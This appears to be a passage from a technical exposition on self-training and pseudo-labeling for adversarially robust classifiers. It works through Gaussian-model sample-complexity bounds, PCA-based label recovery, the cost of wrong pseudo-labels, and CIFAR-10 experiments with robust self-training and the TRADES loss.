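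A direct calculation gives a much smaller number, about 1,500 pseudo-labeled inputs. The base classifier's standard error is 15.9%, so γ is 0.682. To leading order, m pseudo-labeled inputs are equivalent to γ²m, or 0.465m, correctly labeled ones. A robust error of 0.1% requires about 690 correctly labeled examples, and 690/0.465 is about 1,500. At that size, Oymak and Gulcu's formula gives a signal ratio of 7.57, very close to the required 7.54, so the noise along θ_base makes almost no difference.

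About 240 of the 1,500 pseudo-labels are wrong, yet the final classifier's standard error is practically zero, far below that of the base classifier that supplied the labels. The base classifier is noisy because it estimates μ from only ten points. θ_final estimates μ more accurately because it uses 1,500 points, even though the wrong labels make them about half as useful.

These calculations assume that an attack has the largest possible effect. The effect is smaller if μ is drawn at random, as in the lower bounds. The table gives the number of inputs needed for a robust error of 0.1% under each calculation.

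| | Labeled examples alone | Unlabeled inputs, in addition to ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Carmon and colleagues | 790 | 57,000 |
| Direct calculation, largest possible attack cost | 690 | 1,500 |
| Direct calculation, μ drawn at random | 510 | 1,100 |

So the formula overstates the amount of unlabeled data needed in this example by a factor of 38, mostly because it allows for γ as low as 1/6.

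### Learning from a single label

Uesato and colleagues prove a parallel theorem in which one label is enough. They also set ‖μ‖ = √d and average pseudo-labeled points, but they require the noise to satisfy σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. With one labeled example and

m ≥ cε²√d

unlabeled inputs, where c is a universal constant, the final classifier has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. Their proof gives c = 256 when ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and ¼. For smaller ε, 100 unlabeled inputs are enough. The supervised result of Schmidt and colleagues at the same noise level has a constant of 64, so on paper self-training needs four times as many inputs.

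The single label suffices because the noise is so low. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, the base sample size n₀ equals σ⁴/d, which here is at most 32⁻⁴, or about one millionth. One label is therefore at least about a million times n₀, and the base classifier it produces is more than 99% accurate. So in both theorems, self-training needs enough labels to produce a base classifier with reasonable standard accuracy.

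With noise this low, the problem becomes difficult only in extremely high dimensions. For d = 10⁶ and ε = ¼, the formula with c = 256 gives 16,000 unlabeled inputs, but the learner doesn't need any. At the highest noise the theorem allows, the classifier built from the one labeled example has a signal ratio of about 720, and an attack can reduce it by at most 253. One label is enough for robustness at this radius until d exceeds roughly 240 million. The theorem is more useful for understanding how the requirement grows with d than for calculating how many inputs a particular case needs.

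Uesato and colleagues also handle the dependence between noise and pseudo-labels differently. They consider all 2^m ways of assigning signs to m inputs. For any fixed assignment, the signed average of the noise is normal, and the probability that it is much longer than expected is tiny. If that probability is still small after multiplication by 2^m, then with high probability the bound on length holds for every assignment at once, including the one the base classifier produced. This argument is cruder than the rotation, but it works for any base classifier, whereas the rotation requires a linear one because the pseudo-label must depend on a single direction.

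### More data, but not more labels

These results reduce the label complexity of robust learning, which is the number of labeled examples it needs. The total number of examples does not fall, and with self-training it rises by a constant factor. Summaries are sometimes imprecise about this. Uesato and colleagues write that replacing labeled examples with unlabeled ones can dramatically improve the sample complexity of robust learning, and *Robust Alignment* (2026), which reuses their theorem, also describes the sample complexity as dramatically reduced.

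It couldn't fall by much, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to labeled and unlabeled examples together. Suppose some method achieved good robust accuracy from n labeled and m unlabeled examples. A learner with n + m labeled examples could discard m of the labels and run the same method, so the method is also a supervised learning rule for n + m examples. The lower bound covers every such rule. Hence if

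n + m ≤ ε²√(n₀d)/(8 log d),

the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), averaged over a random μ, whatever the learner does with the unlabeled data. Carmon and colleagues use this observation in a later proof about irrelevant unlabeled data.

The same reasoning applies to the exact lower limit that Bhagoji and colleagues derived. In the worked example, the best possible learner needs about 410 labeled examples to reach a robust error of 0.1%, so a learner with ten labels needs at least 400 unlabeled inputs. Self-training by simple averaging needs about 1,100, which is less than three times that minimum.

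In the Gaussian model, robust accuracy takes on the order of ε²√(n₀d) examples in total, up to the factor of log d between the upper and lower bounds. Labeling n₀ of them, the number that gives nontrivial standard accuracy, is enough, though the theorem doesn't show that this many labels are necessary. Carmon and colleagues note that their upper bounds hold for any proportion of the two classes.

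Unlabeled inputs improve the estimate of μ, which lowers standard error as well as robust error. In the worked example, reaching a standard error of 0.1% takes about 100 labels, or ten labels and about 210 unlabeled inputs. Reaching a robust error of 0.1% takes about 510 labels, or ten labels and about 1,100 unlabeled inputs. Robustness requires about five times as much data either way, but with self-training the extra data can be unlabeled.

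### Why there is no adversarial training step

The procedure is ordinary self-training, and the learner computes both averages without perturbing any inputs. The perturbation radius affects only how many inputs the learner needs, not how it computes θ_final. Carmon and colleagues compare the procedure to two steps of expectation–maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting a mixture of distributions to data.

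This is enough because, in this model, a linear classifier with high enough standard accuracy is also robust, regardless of how it was learned. An attack lowers the classifier's signal ratio by at most half of μ's ratio, so a good enough estimate of μ still has a large ratio under attack.

The learner can add an adversarial step by averaging the pseudo-labeled inputs after the worst perturbation, which moves each weight by ε toward zero or past it. With unlimited data, repeating this step leads to the most robust classifier that Dan and colleagues identified. But with 1,500 inputs, the noise in each averaged coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1.45, nearly six times the radius of 0.25. This noise is the learner's main problem, and only more data reduces it.

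The argument depends on the noise being equally strong in all directions. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers noise with a general covariance matrix Σ and an adversary who can move the input by a limited Euclidean distance. The most accurate classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, while the most robust one has weights

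(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with the adversary's radius. If Σ is a multiple of I, both vectors point along μ, and the same classifier is best with and without an attack. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Take two coordinates with mean 1 each and noise variances of 0.01 and 1. The most accurate classifier weights the first coordinate 100 times as heavily as the second, since it is so much less noisy. Against an adversary with a radius of about 1.1, the best ratio is only about 2 to 1, because relying on one coordinate makes the attack easier.

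Clean data can still be enough in that setting, since the robust weights depend only on μ, Σ and the radius, but the learning rule must account for the adversary. Kumano proves this for a simplified transformer that learns a new task from labeled examples in its input, without changing its weights. If the transformer was adversarially trained on many similar tasks beforehand, its robust error on a new task approaches the lowest possible value as the number of clean examples grows. If it had standard training instead, the error does not approach that value, even with unlimited data.

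Image classifiers also differ from the spherical Gaussian model in this respect. When Carmon and colleagues used ordinary self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images, the network had 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

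## Learning the direction from unlabeled points and the sign from one label

Pseudo-label averaging starts from the labels: they produce a base classifier, which labels the other points. Zhai and colleagues reverse the order. In the Gaussian model, the unlabeled points alone show which line the two cluster centers lie on, and a single labeled example then shows which end of the line belongs to the positive class. Their procedure has two steps:

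1. Among all vectors v of length 1, find one that maximizes the sum of (vᵀxᵢ)² over the m unlabeled points.
2. Take one labeled example (x, y). Use θ = v as the classifier if y·vᵀx is positive, and θ = −v otherwise.

The first step is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It needs no labels because (vᵀx)² is the same for x and −x. The average of (vᵀx)² over the distribution is σ² + (vᵀμ)², which is largest when v points along μ or directly against it. In the worked example (d = 10⁶, n₀ = 10, ε = 0.25), this average is 317 times as large along μ as in any perpendicular direction. The method works only if the data vary most along the direction that separates the classes, which may not be true of real data.

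### The theorem and its three lemmas

Zhai and colleagues assume that ‖μ‖ = √d, that σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), and that ε is at most ½. They prove that if d is large enough and m is at least a constant multiple of d, the classifier θ has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.

The first lemma concerns the direction. It adapts a textbook bound on how well a sample reveals the covariance of its distribution. If

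m > d  and  σ√((σ² + d)/(md)) < 1/128,

then with high probability the distance between v and μ/√d, with the better choice of sign, is at most

τ = c₀σ√((σ² + d)/(md)) + c₃.

Here c₀ is a universal constant, and c₃ is a free parameter in the proof, with smaller values making failure more likely. Zhai and colleagues set c₃ to ½. The other part of τ vanishes as d grows, so τ approaches ½. Two unit vectors at distance τ have a cosine of 1 − τ²/2, which is about 7/8 for large d.

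The second lemma shows that the learner chooses the wrong sign with probability at most exp(−d(1 − τ²/2)²/(2σ²)). The labeled example was not used to choose v, so y·vᵀx is normal with mean vᵀμ and standard deviation σ. The exact probability of a wrong sign is therefore Q(vᵀμ/σ). This is also the standard (non-robust) error of the correctly oriented classifier, meaning the probability that it mislabels a new input. If the direction is good enough for robustness, the learner almost never chooses the wrong sign.

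The third lemma, from Schmidt and colleagues, shows that an accurate direction gives a robust classifier. It bounds the robust error by replacing Q(t) in the earlier formula with the simpler upper bound e^(−t²/2). With a cosine of 7/8 and ε at most ½, t is at least (7/8 − ½)√d/σ. Since √d/σ grows at least as fast as d^(1/4), the bound falls below 1% once d is large enough.

### Why the theorem asks for so many points

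The number of unlabeled points required grows as √d for pseudo-label averaging but as d for this theorem. The difference comes only from the condition m > d. The condition with 1/128 requires m to exceed 128²σ²(1 + σ²/d), which grows as √d, but its constant is so large that the worked example needs 52 million points. As a result, m > d is the stricter condition only when d exceeds about 2.7 billion.

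Both conditions belong to the borrowed bound, and principal component analysis works with far fewer points. Let ℓ = ‖μ‖²/σ² be the spike strength, the extra variance along μ as a multiple of the noise variance. As the data grow, the squared cosine between v and μ approaches

(1 − d/(mℓ²)) / (1 + d/(mℓ))

if m > d/ℓ², and zero otherwise. The review *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the formula in this form and credits it to several works, including that of Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*.

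That version keeps d/m fixed as both numbers grow, whereas here d is much larger than m. *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* (Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues, 2014) proves an equivalent formula that lets d grow as any fixed power of m and lets ℓ change with m. Its setting includes the Gaussian model, in which each point is a fixed vector multiplied by a random sign, plus noise.

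None of these works uses the base sample size n₀, but a short derivation brings it in. With ‖μ‖² = d and σ² = √(n₀d), the spike strength is ℓ = √(d/n₀). Then d/ℓ² = n₀ and d/ℓ = √(n₀d), so

squared cosine = (1 − n₀/m) / (1 + √(n₀d)/m).

For the average of n labeled examples, the squared cosine is 1/(1 + √(n₀d)/n). The only difference in form is the term n₀/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of unlabeled points that match n labeled ones:

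m = n + n₀(1 + n/σ²).

When n is below σ², learning without labels requires fewer than 2n₀ extra points. The number of unlabeled points needed for robustness therefore grows as √d, just as the number of labeled points does.

### The worked example

Reaching a robust error of 0.1% takes about 690 labeled examples if an attack has the largest possible effect. The formula for unlabeled data adds 12 points to that number, so about 705 unlabeled points and one label are enough. The probability that the one label gives the wrong sign is about 2 in 10¹⁴.

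At that size, the angle between v and μ is still about 65 degrees. Zhai and colleagues' proof reduces it to about 29 degrees, much smaller than this radius requires.

Pseudo-label averaging needed about 1,500 unlabeled points, more than twice as many. Principal component analysis needed fewer because it also averages labeled points, in a sense, but with better labels. Its direction v is a weighted sum of the data points, a fact that *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (Fan and Wang, 2015) uses in its proofs. The weights form the leading eigenvector of the m × m matrix of inner products xᵢᵀxⱼ, and they act as pseudo-labels that come from comparing the unlabeled points with each other.

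Feldman (2021), in *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios*, analyzes these weights when d is much larger than m. In the notation used here, the squared cosine between the weights and the true labels approaches 1 − n₀/m. With 705 points, it is above 0.98, and practically every weight has the right sign, up to a flip of all the signs together. By comparison, 84% of the base classifier's pseudo-labels are correct.

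### The threshold at n₀ points

The inner product of two points is about +d if they belong to the same class and −d if they don't, plus noise with a standard deviation of about √n₀·d. In the worked example, the sign of this product correctly shows whether the points share a class only 62% of the time. The matrix of inner products among all m points combines the evidence from these pairs. Its signal strength is md and its noise strength is about √(n₀m)·d, and the two are equal when m = n₀. With fewer points, noise determines the matrix's leading direction, and the cosine between that direction and μ tends to zero.

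Montanari and Wu (2022) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Diverging Aspect Ratios* that no method can sort n₀ or fewer unlabeled points into their two clusters better than chance, but that some method can with more than n₀. The result assumes that d/m goes to infinity and that the coordinates of μ are random. They also simulated several clustering methods with 100 points in 2,000 dimensions, and accuracy began to rise above chance near the predicted threshold.

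Just above the threshold, the signal ratio is about √(m/n₀ − 1), compared with √(n/n₀) for labeled examples, so 2n₀ unlabeled points give as good a direction as n₀ labeled ones. But these formulas describe large samples. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that for fixed m and d there is no sharp cutoff, and the probability of losing the direction grows as the noise increases. In the worked example the threshold is only ten points, so the change would be gradual.

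Robustness requires far more than n₀ points when d is large, so the threshold hardly matters for robust learning. Fan and Wang describe the limit in which m grows in proportion to d/ℓ, which is √(n₀d) here. In this limit n₀/m goes to zero, and the leading direction is as accurate as the average of m labeled examples.

### Expectation–maximization as repeated soft labeling

Pseudo-label averaging can also be improved by repeating it. Expectation–maximization does this with soft labels. If θ is the current estimate of μ, the probability that x belongs to the positive class minus the probability that it belongs to the negative class is tanh(θᵀx/σ²). This number lies between −1 and 1 and is close to zero for uncertain points. The algorithm uses it as the label in a new average,

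θ_new = (1/m) Σ tanh(θᵀxᵢ/σ²)·xᵢ,

and repeats the two steps until θ stops changing. Labeled examples can join the average with their true labels. Replacing tanh with the sign gives ordinary pseudo-labels.

With the ten-label base classifier from the worked example, more than 99% of the soft labels are within 0.01 of +1 or −1, although 16% have the wrong sign. The formula uses the base classifier θ in place of μ, but noise makes θ about 18 times as long as μ, which inflates the scores.

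Repeating the procedure on the same points doesn't correct these errors either. Each point is part of the average that labels it in the next round, and its inner product with itself is about σ²d, thousands of times the signal in its product with any other point. With 1,500 points, a point's own term adds about 2.1 million to its score in the direction of its old label. The other points together add about 0.7 million in the direction of the true label, which is too little to correct any of the 240 wrong labels.

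The remedy is to score each point with an average of only the other points. The second round then labels practically every point correctly. The remedy also reduces the number of points needed to about 690. With 690 points, the first average has a standard error of about 3 in 100 million, so the second average is practically the same as one computed with true labels.

Montanari and Wu make a similar correction. They subtract the noise's average contribution from the diagonal of the matrix of inner products, then run approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that can achieve the best clustering accuracy they derive. Principal component analysis doesn't need this correction because subtracting the same number from every diagonal entry leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

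The table compares the unlabeled points each method needs for a robust error of 0.1% in the worked example.

| Method | Labels | Unlabeled points, largest attack cost | Unlabeled points, μ drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label averaging, one round | 10 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Pseudo-label averaging, two rounds, each point scored by the others | 10 | 690 | 510 |
| Leading direction, with the sign from one label | 1 | 705 | 520 |

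### How much more labels can add

Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, calculated the lowest standard error that any method can reach with both kinds of data. Their result has a simple reading in the present notation. The best classifier is as accurate as the average of N labeled examples, where

N = n + m·h(r),  h(r) = average of tanh(r² + rZ).

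Here r is the classifier's own signal ratio and Z is a standard normal variable. Each labeled example counts as 1, and each unlabeled point counts as h(r), which is between 0 and 1. Because r and N depend on each other, we have to solve for them together.

At a signal ratio of 1, h(r) is about 0.55, so an unlabeled point is worth a little more than half a labeled one. A hard pseudo-label at the same ratio is worth 0.47 of a labeled point. At the ratio of 7.5 that robustness requires in the worked example, h(r) is practically 1, so once the first label has determined the sign, another label is worth no more than another unlabeled point.

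Lelarge and Miolane keep d/m fixed, but Montanari and Wu reach the same conclusion when d/m goes to infinity and m grows in proportion to √(n₀d). In that limit, a learner can recover nearly all the labels up to a common sign and estimate μ as accurately as if it had known them. Their theorem on estimating μ excludes labels that are symmetric around zero, because the unlabeled data don't determine the sign in that case. One labeled example removes that obstacle.

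The same argument applies to any supervised method, including the best possible one, which needs about 410 labeled examples by Bhagoji and colleagues' limit. With 410 unlabeled points, principal component analysis recovers every label with near certainty, except that all of them may be flipped together. A learner can use one true label to fix the sign, then apply the best supervised rule to the recovered labels. It can therefore reach the limit of about 410 total examples with only one label.

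Labels matter most when the total number of points is near n₀, the only range where combining labeled and unlabeled data clearly beats using either alone. This range is narrow. Lelarge and Miolane found that with far fewer points, unlabeled data add little and training on the labels alone is nearly optimal. With far more, nearly all the useful information comes from the unlabeled data. *Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised learning with uncertain labeling* (Léger, 2024) extends the calculation to uncertain labels.

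These limits assume that the learner knows the form of the distribution. Lelarge and Miolane see similar diminishing returns on real images, where the learner doesn't know it. They cite MixMatch, a method that reached a standard error of 11.08% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 6.24% with 4,000, compared with 4.17% for supervised training on all 50,000. They also note that when labels are very scarce, too few remain for a validation set to tune the training method.

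## What wrong pseudo-labels cost

In the worked example (d = 10⁶, n₀ = 10, ε = 0.25), the base classifier mislabels 16% of the unlabeled inputs. Pseudo-label averaging needs about 1,500 of these inputs to match 690 correctly labeled ones. A base classifier makes more mistakes on a harder task or with fewer labels. The Gaussian model shows how the harm from wrong pseudo-labels grows with the error rate, and which part of that harm more data can't remove.

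### The price in additional inputs

Let p be the base classifier's error rate. The agreement factor γ is then close to 1 − 2p. Since m pseudo-labeled inputs are worth about γ²m correctly labeled ones, matching n correctly labeled examples takes

m = n/γ² = n/(1 − 2p)².

For p = 16%, the factor 1/γ² is about 2.2. If the learner could find and discard the mislabeled inputs, it would need only 1.2 times as many inputs. But each mislabeled input also cancels the signal of a correctly labeled one, and discarding both inputs in every such pair would make the factor 1.5. The learner can't identify these pairs, so they stay in the average and add noise without signal, which raises the factor from 1.5 to 2.2.

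The table applies the formula to the worked example, for a robust error of 0.1%.

| Error rate p | Labels that produce it | γ | 1/γ² | Pseudo-labeled inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 850 |
| 16% | 10 | 0.68 | 2.2 | 1,500 |
| 33% | 2 | 0.34 | 8.7 | 6,000 |
| 45% | – | 0.10 | 100 | 69,000 |

The error rate here is already 38% with a single label, so a rate of 45% would have to come from another source, such as a base classifier trained on somewhat different data.

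At p = 50%, no number of unlabeled inputs is enough. The base classifier's direction is perpendicular to μ, correct and wrong pseudo-labels cancel, and the average contains no signal. Above 50%, γ is negative and the average points toward −μ, so adding data makes the classifier more reliably wrong.

### What more data does not remove

The formula for m ignores the noise along the base classifier's own direction, which doesn't average out because the pseudo-labels depend on it.

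Let u be the vector of length 1 along θ_base, and let s be the base classifier's signal ratio, so that p = Q(s). Measure an input's noise along u in units of σ, counting it as positive if it points toward the input's true class. This noise is a standard normal variable g, and the pseudo-label is correct when g is above −s. Correct pseudo-labels leave g as it is, and these inputs contribute φ(s) to the average, where φ is the standard normal density. The mislabeled inputs would contribute −φ(s), but their wrong labels flip the sign, which adds another φ(s). With unlimited inputs, the final classifier therefore approaches

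γμ + 2σφ(s)u.

Oymak and Gulcu's formula for the angle between θ_final and μ contains the same term. In the worked example s is 1, so the leftover noise has length 27, compared with 683 for the signal. This noise is almost perpendicular to μ and tilts the final classifier by about 2 degrees. The tilt is 0.7 degrees when 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, 7 degrees when 33% are wrong, and 24 degrees when 45% are wrong.

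In a fixed dimension, some angle to μ remains even as m grows, because the variance of the averaged noise goes to zero but its mean does not. Carmon and colleagues write in their proof outline that the angle goes to zero because the variance does, but their full proof allows for the remaining angle, and the theorem is unaffected. This angle is roughly proportional to σ/‖μ‖, which equals (n₀/d)^(1/4), so it goes to zero as d/n₀ grows.

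The leftover noise hardly matters for robustness in the worked example. A tilt of 2 degrees lowers the highest possible signal ratio from 17.78 to 17.77, and even a tilt of 24 degrees leaves it at 16.2, far above the 7.54 that robustness requires. The noise raises the number of inputs needed at p = 45% from 69,000 to about 72,000 and barely changes the other rows of the table. It prevents a single round from reaching a robust error of 0.1% with any amount of data only when the base classifier's error rate exceeds about 49%.

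### Repeating the procedure

A second round of pseudo-labeling starts from a better classifier, so γ moves toward 1 and φ(s) toward zero, which reduces both harms. The effect is easiest to see when the noise is stronger relative to the signal, as in Oymak and Gulcu's example with 400 dimensions, 20 labels and σ = 0.75‖μ‖. By their formula, the base classifier is 73 degrees from μ. With unlimited new inputs in each round, the angle falls to 50 degrees, then 20, then 5. The standard error falls from 35% to 19%, then 10.4%, then 9.2%, close to the lowest possible value of 9.1%.

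Pseudo-labeling in several rounds also reduces the amount of data needed. In the worked example, a first round with 100 inputs reduces the error rate from 16% to about 2%, and a second round then needs about 740 new inputs, for a total of 840 instead of 1,500. The reduction is much larger for a weak base classifier. Starting from an error rate of 45%, three rounds with about 1,100, 150 and 740 inputs are typically enough, compared with roughly 70,000 inputs in a single round. Most of the 1/γ² factor in the data requirement therefore comes from labeling all the data with the first classifier.

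A round with too few inputs can also make the classifier worse. Oymak and Gulcu define a threshold at which the new classifier is exactly as good as the old one. With ten labels in the worked example, this threshold is about 22 inputs. They also find that discarding inputs with low-confidence pseudo-labels helps, especially when unlabeled data are scarce. In the worked example, discarding the least confident fifth or so modestly reduces the requirement, from 1,500 inputs to about 1,340, including the discarded ones. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a heuristic calculation, favoring relatively reliable pseudo-labels and large updates when only a few rounds are possible.

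These calculations apply when every round uses new inputs. In Oymak and Gulcu's simulations, 20 rounds on the same inputs improved on a single round, but three rounds with new inputs did noticeably better. They attribute the difference to confirmation bias, in which a classifier trained on its own mistakes keeps repeating them. But three new batches also contain three times as much data, which explains part of the advantage.

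Oymak and Gulcu do not prove that repeated averaging converges to the best classifier. Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, prove convergence for a related method, and for a somewhat wider family of noise distributions than the Gaussian. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Pseudo-label a small new batch with the current weights.
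2. Take a gradient step that makes the classifier more confident in those labels.
3. Rescale the weights to length 1.

The loss depends only on the direction of the weights, so the gradient is always perpendicular to them. This avoids the leftover bias, which lies along the current weights. In the perpendicular directions the noise averages to zero, and the proof shows that the average step turns the weights toward μ whenever the two are not aligned. If ‖μ‖/σ is fixed and the base classifier's error rate is below a certain constant, about d/η² unlabeled inputs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the standard error within η of the lowest possible value.

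If the two clusters are far enough apart, a number of labels proportional to d is enough to train such a base classifier. When ‖μ‖/σ is fixed, n₀ is also proportional to d, so this number grows no faster than n₀. The maximum error rate the theorem allows for the base classifier is a more serious limitation. For Gaussian noise, Frei and colleagues' formula puts it at 0.16% or less, so the theorem doesn't cover a base classifier with a 16% error rate. Oymak and Gulcu's formula shows that much weaker classifiers improve too, so this threshold is probably due more to the method of proof than to a real limit. Frei and colleagues also point out that clustering methods designed for mixtures need fewer unlabeled inputs, about d/η.

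### Wrong labels on CIFAR-10

Uesato and colleagues measured how much wrong pseudo-labels harm robust training of neural networks. They set aside 20,000 CIFAR-10 images for training base classifiers and used another 20,000 for robust training, 4,000 with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. In one set of runs, they created errors by replacing true labels with a random wrong class. In the other, they used the actual mistakes of base classifiers, which had error rates of 7% to 48% after training on between 500 and 20,000 images.

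| | Random flips | Base-classifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates with nearly flat robust accuracy | 1% to 20% | 7% to 23% |
| Highest error rate | about 50% | 48% |
| Gain in robust accuracy at that rate, compared with no unlabeled data | 8.0 points | 6.3 points |

Even with half the labels randomly flipped, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points. The result was different for standard training on the same kinds of pseudo-labels, which tolerated random flips fairly well but lost 0.78 points of standard accuracy for every additional point of label error when the errors came from the base classifier. The new network mostly reproduced the base classifier's predictions, including its mistakes.

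### How few labels are enough

Carmon and colleagues varied the quality of the pseudo-labels by changing the number of labels. They kept the labels of 2,000 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and added the remaining CIFAR-10 images, without labels, to their 500,000 unlabeled ones. The total stayed at 550,000 images, and only the pseudo-labels changed. With 8,000 labels, robust self-training had higher robust accuracy than the supervised baseline that used all 50,000. With 2,000 labels, it came within 2 points of the baseline.

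These counts leave out the labels used to select the unlabeled images. Carmon and colleagues chose those images from a much larger web collection, using a classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. For each class, they took the 50,000 images that this classifier assigned to it most confidently. The full set of labels therefore influenced which images the learner saw, and the selection probably favored images that are easy to label. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the filter simulates having mostly relevant unlabeled data, and that a slightly worse filter would change little. A filter trained on only 2,000 labels might be much worse, though. On the other hand, they used only standard training for the base classifier, and a semi-supervised method would probably have produced better pseudo-labels from the same few labels.

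Uesato and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because their unlabeled images were CIFAR-10 images with the labels removed, although people had originally selected those images to fit the ten classes. With 32,000 unlabeled images, robust accuracy was 54.1% with 4,000 labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000. The baseline with 36,000 true labels reached 55.5%. Going from 4,000 labels to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by 6.4 points, so the tolerance for weak base classifiers has limits.

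### Attenuation or stability

Uesato and colleagues believe robust accuracy holds up despite so many wrong labels because the network uses the unlabeled data mainly to learn to keep its predictions stable under perturbation. An image with the wrong label is of little use for learning the correct class, but the network can still learn from it not to change its prediction when an adversary changes the image slightly. The Gaussian model suggests attenuation as another explanation, in which data with some wrong labels behave like a smaller set of correctly labeled examples.

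Attenuation explains the effect of random flips surprisingly well. With ten classes, a learner can still learn from labels with a 50% error rate, because the correct class is still far more common among them than any single wrong one. If the learner averages the inputs that share a label, random flips at error rate p shrink the differences between the class averages by a factor of 1 − 10p/9, which is 0.44 at p = 50%. The effective number of labels shrinks by the square of this factor, so 16,000 pseudo-labeled images are about as useful as 3,200 correctly labeled ones. Adding the 4,000 true labels gives the equivalent of about 7,200 correctly labeled images.

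In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of labeled images from 5,000 to 10,000 raised robust accuracy by 7 points. At that rate, going from 4,000 to 7,200 labeled images would add about 6 points; Uesato and colleagues observed a gain of 8.0. A similarly rough estimate puts the loss from flipping half the labels at about 9 points, consistent with the observed drop of less than 10. The two groups used different networks and attacks, so the close match may be partly luck, but the random-flip results don't require a separate explanation based on stability.

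Attenuation works much less well on the base classifiers' own mistakes. In the Gaussian model, averaging removes nearly all of their effect. But a neural network can learn another network's systematic mistakes, and the slope of −0.78 shows that it largely does. Carmon and colleagues found that, with few labels, the robust network's standard accuracy was only slightly higher than its base classifier's.

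The stability explanation fits these systematic errors better. A network can copy the base classifier's mistakes and still become more stable on the images that the base classifier labels correctly. The mistakes may also do little harm because they fall mostly on difficult images, which an adversary could probably make the network misclassify even if it had learned from true labels. This would explain why robust accuracy hardly changed until the error rate exceeded 23%.

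Training on stability alone, without pseudo-labels, is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. With few labels, Uesato and colleagues got about 60% of their best method's gain this way on CIFAR-10 and about 90% on SVHN. With all the CIFAR-10 labels, Carmon and colleagues gained far less from it than from fixed pseudo-labels. If the model learned only stability from the unlabeled images, the two methods should have done about equally well. The comparison isn't clean, because the targets in stability training were less accurate, but it suggests that accurate pseudo-labels contribute something beyond stability.

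## Robust self-training with neural networks

In the Gaussian model, self-training produces a robust classifier without perturbing any inputs. On CIFAR-10, the same approach produced a neural network with no robustness, so Carmon and colleagues use robust training for the final classifier. The base classifier still gets ordinary training, because it only has to label unperturbed images accurately.

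### The algorithm

A neural network gives each class y a probability p(y|x). Its standard loss on an example,

L_standard(x, y) = −log p(y|x),

is small when the network gives the label y a high probability. Robust self-training has three steps:

1. Train a base classifier by minimizing the total standard loss on the labeled examples.
2. Give each unlabeled input x̃ⱼ a pseudo-label ỹⱼ, the class that the base classifier considers most likely.
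3. Train a new network by minimizing Σ L_robust(xᵢ, yᵢ) + w Σ L_robust(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ), where the first sum covers the labeled examples and the second the pseudo-labeled ones.

The unlabeled weight w sets how much a pseudo-labeled example counts relative to a labeled one. A value below 1 makes sense if the unlabeled inputs come from a somewhat different source or their pseudo-labels are less accurate. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues filled half of every training batch with labeled images and half with unlabeled ones. They had ten times as many unlabeled images, so w was effectively 0.1. On SVHN, where all the images came from the same dataset, they drew every batch from a single pool, so w was 1.

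Any robust training method can supply L_robust. Carmon and colleagues use the loss from TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues:

L_robust(x, y) = L_standard(x, y) + β · max KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the maximum is over all x′ within the perturbation radius of x, and β is 6. The learner approximates the maximum in ten steps. Each step changes the pixels slightly to increase the divergence, then moves any pixel that has changed by more than the radius back to that limit.

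The two terms are smooth versions of the standard error and the stability loss, and only the first depends on the label.

Without its entropy penalty, rVAT, the version with moving targets, minimizes the same sum as robust self-training except for one term, the standard loss on the pseudo-labels. That term therefore accounts for the six-point difference in robust accuracy on the large network.

### Two variants from Uesato and colleagues

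Uesato and colleagues also train a base classifier and fix its pseudo-labels, but they use different robust losses. Their first variant, UAT-FT (unsupervised adversarial training with fixed targets), uses ordinary adversarial training. It searches for the x′ that makes the pseudo-label least likely and trains the network to predict the pseudo-label there. The second, UAT++, adds to this loss the divergence between the network's outputs at x and x′.

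| Method | Where the network must predict the pseudo-label | Weight of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training with the TRADES loss | At the original input | 6 |
| UAT-FT | At the perturbed input | 0 |
| UAT++ | At the perturbed input | 5 |

UAT++ likely did better than UAT-FT partly because the divergence limits overfitting. By the end of training, UAT-FT classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, while UAT++ stayed below 80% on the same schedule.

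Carmon and colleagues conclude that comparing the two groups' results can't show whether the TRADES loss or UAT++ is better, because the groups used different networks, batch sizes and unlabeled images.

### Stability training and certified robustness

A test with a particular attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more errors. Carmon and colleagues therefore also trained a version whose robustness they could certify. It replaces the worst small perturbation in the loss with larger random noise:

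L_robust(x, y) = L_standard(x, y) + β · average of KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + noise) ).

The noise is normal with a standard deviation of s = 0.25 in each coordinate, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This method, called stability training, does not search for x′, so each training step takes much less computation.

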